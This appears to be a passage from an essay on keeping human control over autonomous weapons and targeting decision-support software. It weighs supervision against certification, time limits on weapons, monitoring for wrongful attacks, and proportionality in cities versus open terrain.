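The most serious objection is that nobody may be able to notice when the situation changes. Wood points out that few people see anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles or long-range artillery as inherently wrong, although no one supervises them to the end. But Dean Korsak, a retired American officer, told Task & Purpose that a mine, once in place, can't tell friend from foe and is hard to control or recall.

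The examples differ mainly in how long the weapon acts after a person last looked. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any hour that civilians enter an area. The chance that at least one group has entered after $t$ hours is

$$1 - 0.98^t.$$

This is 2% after one hour, 11% after six and 38% after a day. An artillery shell is in the air for about a minute, while a mine may lie in the ground for decades. Wood's time limits therefore answer much of Korsak's objection, as long as they are short and officers choose them for the particular place. They answer it poorly in a city, where people come and go all day.

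### Where the two approaches fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears if supervision and certification do different jobs. For decision support, a certificate would have to cover the officers and the software together, at a stated pace. If a test team caught most of the planted errors with ten minutes per building, the certificate should apply at that pace and lapse if commanders cut the time to one minute. The limit on pace would then be based on evidence, and commanders would have to run new tests before raising it.

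The officer's task at the moment of attack could also be narrowed to asking what has changed since the last check and whether she knows something the system doesn't, which is where people have the best chance of improving on a machine. She would not redo the software's analysis. Santoro would add operators who watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong, such as unusual patterns in what it attacks.

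People might die before such monitoring revealed a pattern. If the share of wrongful attacks rose from 1% to 5%, monitors would expect five wrongful attacks in every 100 instead of one, and they would have to find out what each attack had hit. They would respond faster if they watched for changes they could see without investigating each attack, such as a sudden rise in nominations from one district, and suspended the system while someone looked into them.

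Wood considers decision support worse for human control than autonomous weapons, but he accepts that design and training can change its effect. A person who deploys an autonomous weapon has to work out in advance what it should attack, so the weapon extends her will. Decision support usually gives its recommendation first, and people tend to fit their thinking around it, which Wood calls "will-offloading". An officer could instead start by writing down what she is looking for, such as command posts that two recent sources confirm and where nobody lives, and then have the software search for matches. She would be setting the policy and checking the results, which is close to what both camps want.

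Heller's advice conflicts with that of Amoroso and colleagues when a person's approval makes the results of an individual attack worse. Heller would remove the approval, while Amoroso and colleagues would slow the process until the approval was worth having. They want a person there to catch failures, take responsibility and act as a moral agent, and better accuracy would replace only the first of these. If a force follows Heller's advice, the officer no longer decides on specific targets, the software and the weapon together become an autonomous weapon, and premise 3 is no longer true. People may still have control in Wood's sense, but the force has given up the combined claim in its original form.

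The choice matters most for proportionality. In an open desert, an officer can set limits that make civilian deaths very unlikely and leave the weapon to find the tanks. In a city, she would have to decide before the battle how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy a command post, without knowing which post it will be, how important it will be that day or who else will be in the building.
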